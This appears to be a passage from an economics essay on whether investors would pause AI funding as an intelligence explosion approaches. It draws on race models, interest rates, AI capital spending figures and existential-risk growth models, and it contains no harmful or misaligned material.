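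New goods can change the decision of the investor who refused to pay at γ = 2, with I at 150 and N at 100. Without them, investing brought a gain of 0.003 for a cost of 0.111. In Trammell's model the gain is n² times as large, where n is the range of goods compared with today's, so the investor would pay once AI has made the range about six times as wide. The new goods must be really different from today's. A loaf of bread twice the usual size, to use Trammell's example, doesn't count.

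New goods also affect how economists estimate γ. Suppose the interest rate is four percentage points above impatience and consumption grows by 2% a year. The ordinary rule then gives γ = 2. But if the range of goods has been growing by 1% a year, the true γ is 4, and people saved partly because there would be new things to buy. If an explosion then produced only more of the same goods, the value of money would fall far more than the ordinary estimate implies, and investors would stop even sooner.

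It therefore matters whether AI invents new things or just makes existing ones cheaper. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell said that in the past new goods have probably not outweighed people's tendency to tire of consumption, but that AI could change this with something like an immortality pill. People might then be less willing to give up consumption for safety, because consumption would be so good. New products could therefore keep investors paying but also make them more reckless.

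Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes a similar argument by Nicholas Decker. Televisions have become better as well as cheaper, and if AI improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later. People would then save more, and interest rates might fall as AGI approached, so a low rate wouldn't show that savers thought AGI was far away. But this conclusion holds only if AI brings improvements that no quantity of the old goods could match. If a television twice as good is like having two televisions, people are just richer, and at γ = 2 an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before.

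The chance of a longer life is the clearest candidate for what would keep investors paying. Suppose life is worth living when consumption is above a fiftieth of today's level. At γ = 2, an extra period of life after the explosion would be worth nearly 50 units of wellbeing, while giving up a tenth of today's consumption lowers wellbeing by 0.111. If a treatment that provided the extra period cost 120 times today's consumption, investors with 150 times today's consumption could buy it and non-investors with 100 times could not. Even a 1-in-450 chance that investing would make this difference would justify it. But the price would have to be between what the two groups could afford, and an AI that made everything else cheap might also make the treatment cheap enough for non-investors.

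Status doesn't lose its value in this way. Someone who cares only about how their consumption compares with other people's would consume 1.5 times as much as their neighbours if they alone invested. At γ = 2 that is a gain of 0.333, three times the cost. If everyone else invested as well, refusing would leave this person consuming a third less than the rest, and the gain from investing would rise to 0.5. As with Maresca's households, everyone would bear the cost without getting ahead of the others. A person who also cares about consumption for its own sake would invest if relative position made up about a third of their wellbeing.

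### A rival who might not wait

A government or a founder may want to win more than they want to be rich. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan starts from the usual advice about a costly, uncertain project that nobody can undo, which is to wait. A firm that waits may learn that the project is a mistake before it has spent the money. Waiting also leaves more time for safety research. Tan writes the chance that AGI is safe as

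π = 1 − e^(−at)

where t is the years of research and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.3, the chance is 26% after one year, 78% after five and 95% after ten.

A rival can make waiting worthless. Let V be the value of safe AGI, C the cost of deploying it, X the harm that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and s the loser's share of the prize. The two sides then expect

Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)X − C

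Follower: sπV − (1 − π)X

The shared harm X cancels when a country compares the two lines, so leading is better whenever V is above C/[(1 − 2s)π]. But deploying gives the leader a positive return only if V is above [C + (1 − π)X]/[(1 − s)π].

With C at 10, X at 200, π at 80% and nothing for the loser, those two thresholds are 12.5 and 62.5. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each side would rather lead. A catastrophe ten times as harmful would raise the second threshold to 512.5 and leave the first at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

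A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. In the example, if a country believes its own AGI is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, that difference is worth 10 to it, which covers the whole cost of deploying.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, in which case both would get 0, which is better than losing 26 or 40. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will go ahead regardless, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the countries choose before the race starts. In that model, both can hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of going first. Even in Tan's account, a leader who could reliably see that its rival was years behind would have time to wait. But a country that saw through the same monitoring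 that its rival was about to finish might panic.

None of this gives a small saver a reason to buy shares, because one person's purchase doesn't determine which country wins. The reasoning applies to people who can determine that, and they may be able to raise the money in other ways.

### Money without willing savers

Governments are the obvious example of investors who could keep paying, because they can tax everyone. They may also want AI for military reasons. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft of the same work, cites China's state-backed data centres as part of an arms race with the United States. A government that borrowed instead of taxing would have to persuade savers to lend, and savers who expected to be rich would demand high interest.

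An AI company can also pay for its next system out of revenue. It could instead pay that money out as dividends, and shareholders who wouldn't give up consumption to buy new shares should prefer that. But many shareholders have little say, particularly where a founder controls the votes.

Investors may also need to reinvest just to keep what they have. Trammell told Epoch AI that AI companies have so little protection from competitors that customers soon leave for whoever has the better model. If a company would lose $40 a year in profit unless it spent $100 on its next model, that spending is like the faster project in the earlier example, which was worth funding until about 2.4 years before the explosion.

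AI systems that do research could reduce the amount of money needed to reach an intelligence explosion. In that example, investors cut funding to 42% of its full level, which kept the explosion 2.4 years away on average. If AI systems then doubled each year what a dollar could achieve, funding would have to halve each year to keep the explosion that far away, falling to 21% after one year and about 5% after three. At some point the company could cover the remaining amount from its own revenue, and investors could no longer delay the explosion by leaving.

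This assumes that the doubling continues. Trammell doubts that progress can speed up without limit as researchers multiply. If a factory brought in thousands of engineers, adding more would soon make no difference to what it could improve in the next five minutes. AI researchers also need chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for.

### Ways of sharing the gains

Suppose one person in ten invests, and AI raises average consumption to 105 times today's level. If the investors keep nearly everything, they might consume 1,005 times as much as today and everyone else 5 times as much. At γ = 2, giving up a tenth of today's consumption lowers utility by 0.111 now and raises it by 0.199 later, so people invest. Moving 36 units from each investor to the others, less than 4% of what each investor has, raises the others' consumption, N, from 5 to 9. The gain from investing falls to 0.110,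 and people stop investing. The loss of 36 units barely affects this decision; people stop because they could now live well without investing.

Competition can bring about this transfer without anybody planning it. If several companies sell equally good AI, they have to cut their prices, and the gains go to their customers. This raises N and lowers I. If it goes far enough, investors end up no better off than anyone else, and nobody has a selfish reason to invest at any γ. Trammell describes a family of growth models in which people innovate only if they expect a temporary monopoly, and the same problem arises in those models without an intelligence explosion.

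Taxes also raise N and lower I. Chen considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but leaves the typical household with a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners, even with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted, would lift the household to 3.5 times its old consumption. Chen therefore thinks governments should consider designing such transfers in advance. But at γ = 4, the tax also reduces the value to the household of an extra dollar after the singularity from 16 times its value today to about 1/150 of its value today. A household that trusted the government to collect this tax would no longer need AI shares as insurance.

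A company could instead promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which is known as a windfall clause. Like a tax, it raises N and lowers I if people believe it. It costs shareholders nothing unless those profits arrive, so early investors keep the ordinary profits they rely on. A company might make such a promise to avoid a heavier tax later. Savers who believed the promise would still hold back from investing if it meant they could live nine times better without doing so.

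In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes turning non-investors into investors. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Even rival powers could buy them, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

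Share ownership is very unequal, but Bostrom argues that ownership of a project belonging to one country would be even more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

Open investment doesn't raise N by itself. Someone who can't afford shares gets nothing from being allowed to buy them, unless a charity or a government buys some on their behalf. Anyone given shares this way benefits without giving anything up, which is what makes people stop paying. For those who can afford shares, open investment mainly makes I more certain. In the example where N is 5, an investor who saw a 50% chance that the government would confiscate their gains would value investing at 0.0995 and refuse. If Bostrom's safeguards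 cut that chance to 10%, the value would rise to 0.179 and they would pay.

Bostrom also considers whether any of this would matter in a world of astronomical wealth. A single investor with 1,000 galaxies could divide 0.1% of them among everyone else alive, and each person would get about ten solar systems without having invested anything, enough to meet most people's needs many times over. Bostrom replies that such wealth might never arrive, that some people want more than others have, and that the prospect may seem too unreal to comfort anyone beforehand. The last point is also a reason to expect less of an investment pause, since the prospect of shared abundance can only deter savers from investing if they believe in it.

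### Would shared abundance make rivals careful?

If countries expected to do well even if a rival built AGI first, they should have less reason to race. Bostrom claims more modestly that shares in an American AGI company might lead America's rivals to make their own projects a little smaller or less urgent, though the shares would not persuade them to give up those projects today. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, the shares might be enough to tip the decision toward stopping.

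In Tan's model, the countries no longer deploy too early if they share the prize evenly enough. With the numbers used earlier, the loser must get at least 44% of it. The required share rises with the harm a catastrophe would cause, but it never exceeds half.

But Tan's countries value every dollar equally. With falling marginal utility, the size of the prize matters as well as how they divide it. Consider a country that can either let its rival win or race for an even chance of winning, which would bring its people 150 times today's consumption. Racing also adds to the risk of human extinction. If life is worth living above a fiftieth of today's consumption, and the country cares only about its own people, the most extra risk it would accept is as follows:

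| What the loser's people would consume | Extra risk accepted at γ = 1 | Extra risk accepted at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's level | 69% | 11% |
| Today's level | 39% | 1% |
| 100 times today's level | 2.3% | 0.003% |

At γ = 2, a country that would have abundance even if it lost is about 300 times less willing to take a risk than one that would stay as it is. At γ = 1, it is still much more careful, but it would accept a 2% chance of killing everyone. So the claim holds for a country that wants its people to live well and trusts its rival to share.

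Tan relies on a treaty to make the winner hand over part of the prize. This trust is hard to justify, because Tan also assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field, including war, and such a winner could ignore the treaty. Bostrom suggests putting some of the data centres abroad and making them shut down unless enough countries keep sending a coded message of approval. This might hold an American company to its promises while it still needed those data centres. But a country that expected to be conquered if it lost would accept almost any risk to avoid losing, however much wealth its rival promised.

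Leaders may also be racing for something that nobody can share, such as military superiority. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of its best AI even to countries that owned shares in it, and that those countries would then want their own. A leader who sincerely believes that the other side is more careless is racing to prevent a catastrophe, and more wealth only strengthens that motive, because people have more to lose.

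## What interest rates and AI spending show

Savers who expect to be rich whether or not they invest have reason to spend their money now, but those who expect to keep the gains from AI for themselves have reason to continue investing. Public data on interest rates and company spending on AI help show which has been happening.

### How to recognise an investment pause

In an investment pause, AI funding would fall while long-term real interest rates rose and people expected AI to become more capable. Funding can also fall for other reasons, but those should produce different patterns in the data.

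| Cause of the fall in funding | Expected AI capability | Long-term real interest rates | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment pause | Rises | Rise | Households save less and spend more |
| Burst bubble | Falls, or looks less profitable | Fall | Profit forecasts fall along with share prices |
| Shortage of finance | Little change | Usually rise | Companies with plenty of cash keep building while borrowers stop |
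| Deliberate pause | Little change, or rises | Little change | A firm or government announces it and turns down money it could have had |

An investment pause is most easily confused with an ordinary shortage of finance, because borrowing is expensive for companies in both. In a pause, savers lend less to AI companies because they are spending the money on themselves, while in an ordinary shortage they may be lending as much as ever, but to a government with a large deficit.

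Interest rates and investment are also more informative together than separately. The interest rate is the price of savings, so if it rises along with investment, borrowers probably want more money. If it rises while investment falls, savers are probably offering less, as they would in an investment pause. Since 2022, real interest rates and AI spending have both risen substantially.

### The interest-rate test

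In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates to infer when investors expect transformative AI. By the Ramsey rule, savers who expect either explosive growth or extinction should demand high real rates. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so investors either thought such AI was decades away or were badly wrong.

Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates, because growth might raise them while fear of extinction lowers them. Betting markets would be better than either, but in *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Halperin complains that no long-term market lets people bet serious money on when advanced AI will arrive.

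The test works only if expected growth moves interest rates, and earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. In a November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues argued that those studies had measured real rates badly, mostly by taking the interest rate on ordinary bonds and subtracting a statistical estimate of future inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. They had data from Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. They compared each year-end real rate with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years and found that growth tended to be faster after high rates.

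This comparison provides less evidence than the number of points on the graphs suggests, because most of the points cover overlapping periods. The British data end in 2022 and span less than two separate 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues therefore also tested whether real rates rose when professional forecasters became more optimistic about long-term growth, and whether rates responded to bursts of valuable patents, which change growth prospects for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. They also used forecasters' inflation predictions to calculate real rates on ordinary bonds in 89 countries. In all of these tests, higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates.

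The appendix to the paper's latest version, from June 2026, describes exceptions in which real rates could stay flat or fall even though people expect faster growth, including when consumers are short-sighted or AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods. The greater difficulty is that the data come from economies where expected growth changed by a percentage point or two, while the test applies the result to growth of 30% a year.

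### What today's rates rule out

Real interest rates are now high by recent standards. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.87% in mid-July 2026 (Richter, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026). By 23 November it had reached 3.19%, with the five-year and ten-year equivalents at 2.58% and 2.78%, according to the German financial site aktiencheck.de (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). On 19 November, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at any auction of such bonds since July 2002 (aktiencheck.de, *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026).

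Halperin didn't think interest rates were high enough to show that markets expected an explosion. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the time of the March interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026). Halperin called that the highest rate in 20 or 25 years, but far below what savers would demand if they expected growth of 30% a year, and added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether savers expected growth of 5%.

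A simple calculation shows what rates an investment pause would require. Suppose that savers would accept a real return of 2% a year if there were no prospect of an explosion. If an explosion would make everyone a hundred times richer, savers can treat a bond that pays out afterwards as almost worthless, so a yearly chance of an explosion raises the interest rate in the same way as a yearly chance of extinction. If the chance is the same every year, the rates are as follows:

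| Average wait savers expect until an explosion | Real interest rate they demand |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 3.0% |
| 50 years | 4.1% |
| 20 years | 7.2% |
| 12 years | 10.9% |
| 2.4 years | 55% |

The last two rows use the waits at which investors with γ = 2 stopped funding the slower and faster projects in the earlier example. Actual interest rates are far from the rates in those rows. On these assumptions, a 30-year rate of 3.19% implies an average wait of about 86 years. If savers would normally accept 1%, the same rate implies about 47 years. Both figures are calculated as if AI caused the whole difference, so the expected wait is longer if anything else has pushed rates up.

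However, the 30-year rate is a poor guide to moderate probabilities. If savers thought there was a one-in-four chance of an intelligence explosion within 30 years, they would want only about one percentage point more on a bond that made a single payment at the end. A change in government borrowing could easily hide that difference. The five-year rate is a better test of short timelines, because a one-in-four chance within five years would add about six percentage points.

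These calculations describe savers as a group. A few investors could expect an explosion very soon without moving the market, because most of the money belongs to other people. They also couldn't get rich by lending less and waiting for the explosion, because money would be nearly useless by then. They could profit earlier if other savers came to agree with them. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3.19% to 6%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 55% of its price, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large gain while money still mattered. Losses of about this size do happen; Richter notes that an ordinary 30-year bond that the Treasury sold in August 2020 was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar by July 2026.

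### Why yields fall on good news about AI

AI may not be why real rates have risen. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) calculated that real yields accounted for 92% of the rise in the ten-year interest rate between late February and the start of September. It blamed US government debt of $40 trillion and heavy borrowing by large companies to pay for AI. Such borrowing adds to the demand for savings, whereas an investment pause would reduce the supply. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded that data centres were pushing rates up but that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect for the time being.

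Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked for AI's influence on the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of this rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They fell, however, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. If AI were behind the increase, those periods should account for much of it. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve announcements explained none. The study's data end in 2025, so it doesn't cover the further increase in real yields during 2026.

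*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern over longer periods. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the predicted date moved earlier, but did not clearly change around the other 13.

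The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth for everyone. Taken literally, a simple model with γ = 2 implies that each release either lowered the growth savers expected by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines would total 1.5 points of annual growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

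The prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds of the same length moved apart around the releases. A change in the chance that money becomes worthless cannot fully explain this, because it would affect both bonds equally. Andrews and Farboodi saw no consistent fall in the cost of insuring against a US default. This is evidence against another suggested explanation, that US bonds became safer because faster growth would make it easier for the government to repay its debts.

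People who buy bonds may expect to lose from AI, and this is the explanation that matters most for an investment pause. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier model, in which households compete to own the machines, gave much higher rates. In the new model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Everyone else wants safe savings in case they become poorer, and investors demand a return on shares over 20 percentage points higher than on safe loans, up from 6.

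Low interest rates therefore suggest that savers don't expect an intelligence explosion that will soon make nearly everybody rich, which is the kind that would cause an investment pause. Savers could still expect another kind.

### What companies spend, and what they must expect

Companies have meanwhile increased their AI spending rapidly. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers) by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These five companies account for most of the world's spending on AI data centres, though the totals also include spending on other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses.

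| Year | Capital expenditure by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure from contracts and other commitments. The telecommunications investment boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will total $7.6 trillion over five years.

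Wachter and Wachter use these figures to infer how much more productive the companies' managers think AI has become. They assume that managers invest until the last dollar earns only the return their investors require, which the paper sets at 15% a year. In the model, if AI becomes twice as productive, it is worth owning twice as much AI equipment. The size of the spending surge therefore shows how large an improvement the managers believe in.

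The calculation begins with the equipment the companies already had. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned four times as much, or $620 billion. Let B be the factor by which productivity has risen. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, buy enough to make the stock B times as large, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

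total spending = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

Spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives B = 2.7. Of that, $155 billion replaces old equipment, about $1,050 billion enlarges the stock, and about $1,250 billion maintains the larger stock. If managers believed the improvement would be smaller, they would expect to lose money on the last of these purchases.

Managers may be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. They may also be overbuilding because each expects to win the same customers. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The improvement each would need ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. But all these results rely on the companies' forecasts for 2026 and on Wachter and Wachter's estimates for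 2027, which make up three-quarters of the total.

A 2.7-fold improvement in AI is far smaller than the explosion that would stop people investing. AI was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so on its own the improvement would add about 5% to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider a "singularity" scenario with two more improvements of the same size, which would add 58%. If everyone's consumption rose by 58%, a dollar would still bring 40% as much wellbeing at γ = 2 as it does today. Investors who ended up 1.5 times as rich as non-investors would keep investing. In the earlier example, they stopped only when non-investors became more than three times as rich as today.

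Both the spending and the interest rates are therefore consistent with investors who expect AI to be very profitable but don't expect an intelligence explosion. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a boom like this would raise the interest rate on safe loans by only about half a percentage point, because people would also save more to guard against the uncertainty.

### Why a planner would spend $25 trillion

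The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE in which a single planner decides how much the world should invest in AI. The spending buys computing power, which lets AI take over more kinds of work, and the extra output can pay for more computing power. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, which is more than a fifth of the world's output and about 66 times what the five companies spent.

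Free-riding could produce a gap this large, because the planner counts the whole gain from the explosion, while a small investor counts only the advantage over non-investors. In the earlier example, non-investors end up with 100 times today's consumption and investors with 150 times. The most that each decision-maker would give up today, if the planner expected everyone to reach at least 100 times, is as follows:

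| | Planner | Small investor |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 99% of consumption | 33% of consumption |
| γ = 2 | 50% of consumption | 0.3% of consumption |

The planner would give up about 150 times as much as the small investor at γ = 2, but only three times as much at γ = 1.

Most of the gap has simpler explanations. Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Investors may also doubt that more computing power would automate as much work as it does in GATE, or think that competition would pass most of the gains to customers. Doubt about GATE's explosion fits the evidence better than free-riding does. If investors believed in the explosion and were leaving others to pay for it, they would have little reason to save, and real interest rates would be much higher than 3%.

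### A boom that overvaluation keeps going

Investors may instead be spending too much on AI. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the economist Ricardo Caballero describes how a boom based on exaggerated hopes could still leave the economy permanently richer.

In the model, AI equipment does work that people would otherwise do, and the income from that work goes to the equipment's owners. As these owners get richer, they become more willing to save, so they accept a lower return. In the long run, the return they require is

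R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ (theta) is how much they value wealth for its own sake. Suppose ρ is 6% and θ is 1. Owners with wealth of 1 require 3%, and owners with wealth of 5 require only 1%.

Suppose that ordinary capital earns 3% when wealth is 1, and that AI equipment would earn 2% over a wide range because each new unit supplies its own labour. The economy can stay at a wealth of 1 indefinitely, since nobody there will accept 2%. But owners with wealth above 2 require less than 2%, so they hold AI equipment and keep buying more until shortages of electricity or data lower returns. The economy can therefore settle at either of two levels of wealth, and sensible investors who start at the lower one stay there.

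Overvaluation can move the economy from one to the other. If investors temporarily overestimate what AI earns, share prices rise and companies build more. Disappointing results gradually correct the belief, and share prices fall. If the owners' wealth has passed the threshold by then, the equipment stays in use and wages end up higher than before the boom. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it began. The threshold of 2 is a rough guide, since in the full model it also depends on share prices.

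The owners in Caballero's model have no reason to start an investment pause, because an extra dollar is worth the same to them however rich they are. The argument for a pause depends on an extra dollar being worth less to richer investors. Even so, the model shows why a stock market crash and an investment pause could affect AI development differently. Investors who had overpaid would lose money in a crash, but the data centres they had paid for would remain, whereas a pause would stop new ones from being built.

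In Caballero's model, interest rates rise while the boom lasts and fall below their original level once the economy is rich. The rise in both interest rates and AI spending in 2026 fits the first stage, but it also fits an ordinary boom in which investors are right.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026. This left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

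Since real interest rates were also unusually high, the sell-off resembled an investment pause in some ways, but investors gave different reasons for it. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether the spending would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. These are fears of a shortage of finance, a burst bubble and political restrictions, rather than a belief that AI will succeed so well that investors won't need the money.

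The high interest rates had an ordinary explanation too. In late November, traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate in December at about 95%, according to *US-Anleihen*. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable. If investors require a return of 7% a year instead of 6%, a profit due in 15 years is worth 13% less today.

Share prices can also fall without reducing a company's funding. When one investor sells existing shares to another, the company neither gains nor loses cash. Lower share prices hurt companies that need to sell new shares or borrow, but a company that pays for data centres out of its revenue can keep building them.

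The rise in AI spending since 2023 suggests that investors have not paused so far, but it doesn't show why they keep investing. Most may not expect an intelligence explosion, which would fit the low five-year interest rate. Others may expect one and hope to be among the few who gain from it. The fall in yields after impressive AI releases gives some support to the second explanation, since people who fear losing out have reason to hold both safe bonds and AI shares.

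The record also does not show that investors would keep paying if an explosion looked close. If the argument is right, investment would grow for years and then pause, starting with the projects that take longest to earn back their cost. Companies would cancel or shorten their long-term commitments while real interest rates climbed towards 10%. So far, companies have been adding to their long-term commitments. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun, some of which start as late as 2031, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

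## Whether a slowdown would buy safety, and who could pay for it

If investors invested less as an intelligence explosion approached, AI companies would have less money to make their systems more capable. The explosion would come later, but it would be safer only if people used the delay to reduce the danger and careful developers didn't fall behind reckless ones.

### What an investment pause would do to the risk

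In the earlier example of an investment pause, AI funding fell to 42% of its full level and the average wait for the explosion rose from one year to 2.4 years. Suppose that without the pause the world would spend $6 billion a year on AI safety, the top of the range estimated for 2026. How much safety work this pays for before the explosion depends on how the pause changes the budget.

| | Safety spending per year | Average wait | Total before the explosion |
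|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $6 billion | 1 year | $6 billion |
| Pause, safety budget unchanged | $6 billion | 2.4 years | $14.4 billion |
| Pause, safety budget shrinks in line with AI funding | $2.5 billion | 2.4 years | $6 billion |
| Pause, safety budget falls to a quarter | $1.5 billion | 2.4 years | $3.6 billion |

In the third case, the longer wait only makes up for the smaller budget, so the pause adds no safety work. Governments could keep spending, but donors who hold their wealth in AI companies might not, and a company short of cash may first cut research that doesn't bring in customers. But some safety work needs time more than money. Legislators take months to pass a law however much anyone spends, and researchers learn about a system's faults partly by watching people use it.

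The pause would also change who funds AI. Investors with a high γ, who would accept the least danger in return for wealth, would leave first. A larger share of the remaining money would come from people with a low γ, founders who want to win, and governments that fear a rival.

A careful project might have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches the intelligence explosion first, and a reckless one a 20% chance. If the careful project wins 80% of the time, the overall risk is 8%. If its investors leave and a state-funded reckless project then wins 60% of the time, the risk rises to 14%. The resulting delay would have to cut each project's risk by 43% to bring the total back to 8%.

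Investment could also return suddenly. In the simple version of the pause, investors come back gradually as the wait lengthens, but they might all come back at once if forecasters decided that the explosion was further away than they had thought. Computing power would meanwhile have become cheaper. If its price halves every two years, investors who return after four years can buy four times as much with the same money. Developers could then make a large jump in a few months, leaving safety researchers little chance to study the systems in between.

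### Dangers of standing still and dangers of moving on

Slowing AI development would leave people exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the economic work on technology and extinction treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe. They distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing the next level.

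With state risk alone, going faster is safer. If the world has to pass through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, and spends ten years in each, the risks add up to about 5%. At double the speed they add up to 2.5%. In general, the total is

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Stopping for good at the first stage looks safe, because the risk there is only 0.1% a year, but over a thousand years it would come to 63%. A temporary stop costs much less. Five extra years at the first stage add about half a percentage point.

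This assumes that the later stages really are safe. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why they might be. A planner chooses the share of possible output, x, that people consume, and gives up the rest to make the world safer. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while consuming 10% less cuts the risk by 19%. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more for safety. If γ is above 1, these sacrifices eventually outpace the danger. The yearly risk rises and then falls, in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the risk never falls fast enough and a catastrophe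 is certain in the long run.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's risk at 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on governments responding sensibly to the danger, and they accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse the result.

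Transition risk, by contrast, comes from each step in developing a technology. If development takes ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take a year or a century. Postponing the experiments doesn't reduce that risk, although giving up the last few would. Slowing down reduces the total if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. In the paper's formula, risk per year rises with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). If policy never changes, slowing down lowers the total risk when ζ is above 1, raises it when ζ is below 1 and makes no difference when ζ is 1.

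Speed is safer when policy responds well, because a faster pace gives people a reason to take more precautions. Once the planner has begun giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β and γ are both 2. But this high threshold relies on precautions that cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. The cost of safety equipment that each laboratory must buy rises with the number of laboratories.

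Both kinds of risk can occur together. Suppose the world has ten steps left to take, existing dangers add 0.1% a year, and the risk of each step is 1% multiplied by the number of steps taken per year. Taking one step a year gives a total risk of about 11%, nearly all of it from the steps. Taking one step per decade also gives about 11%, nearly all of it from existing dangers during the wait. Taking one step every three years gives only 6.3%. The latest version of the paper, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), similarly concludes that the safest speed may be limited but is never zero while any state risk exists.

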